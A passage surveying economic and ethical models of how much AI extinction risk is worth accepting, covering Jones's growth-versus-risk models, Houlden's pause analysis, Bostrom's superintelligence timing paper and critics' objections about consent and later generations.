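The economist Charles Jones applies this kind of trade-off to artificial intelligence in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the paper's first model, society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Jones made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

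The model needs a value for being alive, measured in the same units as consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at around $250,000, which is about six times annual consumption per person (about $40,000). Society should keep running the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because at that point a 1 per cent chance of losing everything outweighs a further 10 per cent rise in consumption.

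How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table shows the three utility functions that follow from Jones's assumptions, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's and death has a utility of zero.

| Utility of consumption | Upper limit | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c | None | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
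| 7 − 1/c | 7 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Economists label these curves by γ, a measure of risk aversion, which is 1, 2 and 3 in the three rows. With the logarithmic function (γ = 1), Jones's planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. Expected utility rises only from 6 to 6.7, so the gain in wealth only slightly outweighs the risk. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, none of the three planners should turn the AI on at all.

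People with different incomes should also disagree about using the AI. At a risk of 2 per cent a year and γ = 2, someone with the average American's consumption should refuse to use it, while anyone who consumes less than about 86 per cent of that amount, as most people in the world do, should want to use it.

In Jones's second model, the only choice is whether to adopt the AI for ever or never adopt it. All the extinction risk from adopting it comes at the start. Without it, consumption still grows by 2 per cent a year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. In the last two columns, the AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

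| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to its ceiling of 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for ever, this gain would justify a 14 per cent risk of extinction. But after discounting, ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is 7.1 per cent.

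Lower mortality has a much larger effect because the ceiling on the benefit from consumption does not apply to extra years of life. In the model, people have a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and Jones discounts the future by a further 1 per cent a year, so the future is worth 50 years of life at today's value. Halving mortality raises this to about 67 years, which would justify a 25 per cent extinction risk even if nobody became any richer.

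Jones's figures also give a rough idea of what safety is worth. He values a statistical life at around $10 million, based on how people trade money against small risks of death. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years' consumption, without counting anyone not yet born. How much to spend also depends on how far money can reduce the risk, which the model leaves out.

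### Growth without AI, and pauses

Jones's first model assumes that all growth stops when society turns the AI off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, instead lets consumption keep growing by 2 per cent a year, which weakens the case for continuing to take risks. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 per cent growth while the AI runs and a 1 per cent annual risk, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk of extinction falls from 31 to 14 per cent.

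Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety work. In this scenario, the AI delivers 30 per cent growth, and the pause lowers its annual risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. Because the pause delays growth, it reduces the future's value in most of Houlden's cases, by up to about 0.4 per cent. In the most favourable case, it raises that value by 3.27 per cent. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 per cent.

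Longer pauses can lower the annual risk further. If it falls by about 10 per cent for each year of waiting, a five-year pause lowers it from 1 to 0.6 per cent, and a 13-year pause to 0.27 per cent. In Houlden's original table, the best option was often not to pause, but according to a notice added in August 2025, the code behind the table had found local optima instead of global ones. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some further cases, so the original table is poor evidence against pauses.

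### Longer lives at a risk of extinction

In Jones's model, longer lives justify far more risk than higher incomes do. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes this argument much further. It compares building superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

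His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

so the break-even probability is about 97 per cent. This is the earlier formula with R = 40/1,400.

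At a 97 per cent risk, launching and never launching are equally good, so Bostrom is not recommending that risk. At 96 per cent, launching gives an expected 56 years, compared with 40 for never launching. Launching later, when the risk is lower, may be much better than either, and most of the paper is about that option. Bostrom also considers only the interests of people now alive, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

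The figure is sensitive to how we value very long lives, so the table repeats the comparison under other assumptions. Like Bostrom's models, it assumes a constant yearly chance of death, and it applies any value curve to the average number of years left after discounting.

| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counted equally | 97% |
| 60 years instead of 1,400 | 33% |
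| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, with utility rising as years^0.74 | 93% |
| Both the discount and the curve | 35% |
| 1,400 years, with utility T/(T + 50) | 54% |

The exponent of 0.74, which Bostrom takes as typical from research in health economics, implies that people would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin toss on those terms, and many would surely refuse at much better odds. Someone who would accept at most a 10 per cent risk to double her remaining years, and whose curve has the same general form, should accept at most a 42 per cent risk for the 1,400 years. The research also concerns lives of ordinary length, so it is weak evidence about how people would value their thousandth year.

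### How long to wait

If safety research keeps reducing the risk, waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ the chance after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. In Bostrom's basic timing model, we should launch as soon as the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

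The next table uses this formula to calculate the best delay.

| Risk if launched now | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Under the model, it is best to launch immediately if the risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, because people would die faster than the launch became safer. When the risk falls very quickly, a short wait brings nearly all the benefit of waiting. The longest delays therefore tend to be best when the risk falls at a moderate rate, or when the initial risk is very high.

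Discounting lengthens the delays because it reduces the value of the distant years that a successful launch would add. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the best response to a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead shorten the delays, because each year of waiting postpones the better life. But some risks are too high for any improvement in quality to justify an immediate launch. With the same discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, we should wait whenever the risk is above 34 per cent, however good life would be afterwards.

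Bostrom thinks safety work will progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. When he models this burst of progress, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years.

A pause also allows testing. In one version of the model, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, an average of 50 per cent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A single pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20 per cent, and a single failure raises it to about 80 per cent. The best policy is therefore to choose the launch date based on the test results instead of fixing it in advance. Testing helps only if the people in charge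 are willing to act on a failure.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, then in the basic timing model someone with ten years left to live should want a launch once the risk is below 48 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is below 13 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

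One could reply that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so further years matter much less. This view would give priority to the young and support a longer delay. Bostrom thinks the intuition comes from the illness and loneliness that are now common in old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that they valued the time they had left, though not that they would value another thousand years.

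In practice, nobody can just choose a launch date. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He is less worried about a leading developer pausing to use its head start for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### Objections to counting years of life

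In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the scope of Bostrom's paper and to its omission of consent. He says that Bostrom can avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions by calling them the results of one perspective, while leaving the interests of future generations to later work that may never appear. He also argues that most people would reject the question outright if asked what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

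In an online discussion of the paper, critics of its surgery analogy made the related point that a surgeon asks what the patient wants, while Bostrom's model calculates how many years the patient would gain. Many people now alive want their children to have good lives and want humanity to continue.

Bostrom replied that he was not claiming that only existing people matter. He sees that view as one part of a more plausible ethics, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The paper discusses love for one's children and grandchildren, but suggests that love for parents and grandparents, which favours an earlier launch, roughly cancels it out.

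That reply covers concern for people alive today but not a wish for humanity to continue. To include it, suppose that everyone values humanity's survival as much as F extra years of their own life. The break-even probability becomes

1,360 / (1,400 + F).

The highest acceptable risk of extinction is 91 per cent if F is 100 years, 57 per cent if F is 1,000 and 10 per cent if F is 12,200. The last figure is so large only because the model counts the thousandth year of life as much as the first. If utility is instead T/(T + 50), the acceptable risk falls to 10 per cent when people value humanity's survival about four times as much as the longest possible life. Parents who would die for their children may well care that much.

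Other critics questioned what success and failure would involve. Failure could be worse than death if powerful people or machines kept everyone else in servitude. If it were as bad as 1,400 happy years are good, the break-even probability would fall from 97 to 49 per cent. Success might also benefit only a few people. If failure meant death, but success gave only one person in ten the longer life and the rest lived out their 40 years, the break-even probability would be 77 per cent.

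Some critics thought the model gave too little weight to other ways of extending life, including medical research and preserving brains for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in these areas would be a reason to wait longer. In the paper, he considers a scenario in which the rate of age-related decline falls by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. But he includes falling mortality only as a separate scenario and does not estimate how likely it is without superintelligence.

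Another objection is to a footnote in which Bostrom says his risk figure could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is just as bad as killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, and the second plan seems monstrous. Jones also treats the two cases as equivalent, because an individual has the same chance of dying in both, but he acknowledges that many people see a difference and that this could justify more caution.

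The two plans are no longer equal once we care about later generations. If 97 per cent of ten billion people die, the 300 million survivors may rebuild, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do so. This is Parfit's comparison from the beginning, and a model that counts only the years of people now alive leaves out the difference he thought mattered most.

### When later generations count

Suppose that later generations will contain the 10¹⁴ century-long lives of the stagnant future unless humanity dies out first. A risk at Compton's limit of three in a million then carries an expected loss of 300 million future lives, compared with 7,000 expected deaths among people alive in 1945. For Goetz's trade and Bostrom's longer lives, how much risk is justified depends on who receives the benefit.

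| Benefit | Only people now alive count | Later lives count but gain nothing | Later lives count and gain too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent more utility | 1% | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1,400 years of life | 97% | 0.14% | 93% |

In the middle column, ten billion people gain and everyone who would have come after them bears the risk. A lasting benefit, by contrast, grows with the number of people at risk. Medical knowledge would probably last. But if food or space limits the population, people who live 14 times as long must have fewer children, and the total number of life-years stays the same. Someone who cares only about that total should then accept almost no risk for longer lives.

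Background risk changes the middle column again. Suppose humanity has a 6 per cent chance of dying out without superintelligence, and a successful launch would remove this danger. The break-even probability then rises from 0.14 to 6.1 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from removing the danger rather than from the extra years for people now alive. If superintelligence were also the only way to reach the expanding future, the break-even probability would be almost 100 per cent, as in the original running example.

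In Jones's second model, later generations already count, but discounting reduces their weight. When he discounts them much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if γ is 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent if γ is 3. With no discounting, it falls to zero. Later generations would gain little from infinite consumption, because ordinary growth would bring them close to the ceiling on utility anyway, but they would lose all their utility if humanity went extinct.

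If the AI also halves mortality, lower discounting raises the acceptable risk to about 91 per cent. The figure is this high largely because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a 50 per cent risk. Both results hold only if there is room for the extra people.

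The question of when to launch changes too. Bostrom cites a simple model by Damon Binder in which the aim is to get humanity safely through the transition to superintelligence. The cost of waiting is then the risk that something else wipes out humanity in the meantime. If h is the yearly chance of this, and the launch risk falls at a rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

h / (h + r).

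This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, but it replaces a person's chance of death with humanity's chance of extinction, which is much lower. Suppose that launching now has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that this risk falls by 10 per cent a year. For people now alive, the best delay was eight months, with a launch risk of 19 per cent. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should wait 29 years, until the launch risk is below 1 per cent. Even if the background risk is 20 per cent a century, the best delay is more than 21 years.

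People who care about both themselves and later generations might want something in between. One critic of Bostrom's paper supposed that people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the same example, that sacrifice allows a delay of almost 11 years, which lowers the launch risk from 19 to about 6 per cent.

The case for waiting assumes that an AI catastrophe would destroy the long future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum essay, objects that Bostrom's original argument concerned risks that would permanently eliminate all intelligent life, as a massive asteroid might. An AI that killed everyone could itself survive and spread through space. The case for a long delay would then be much weaker if the machines had good lives, but unchanged if they felt nothing.
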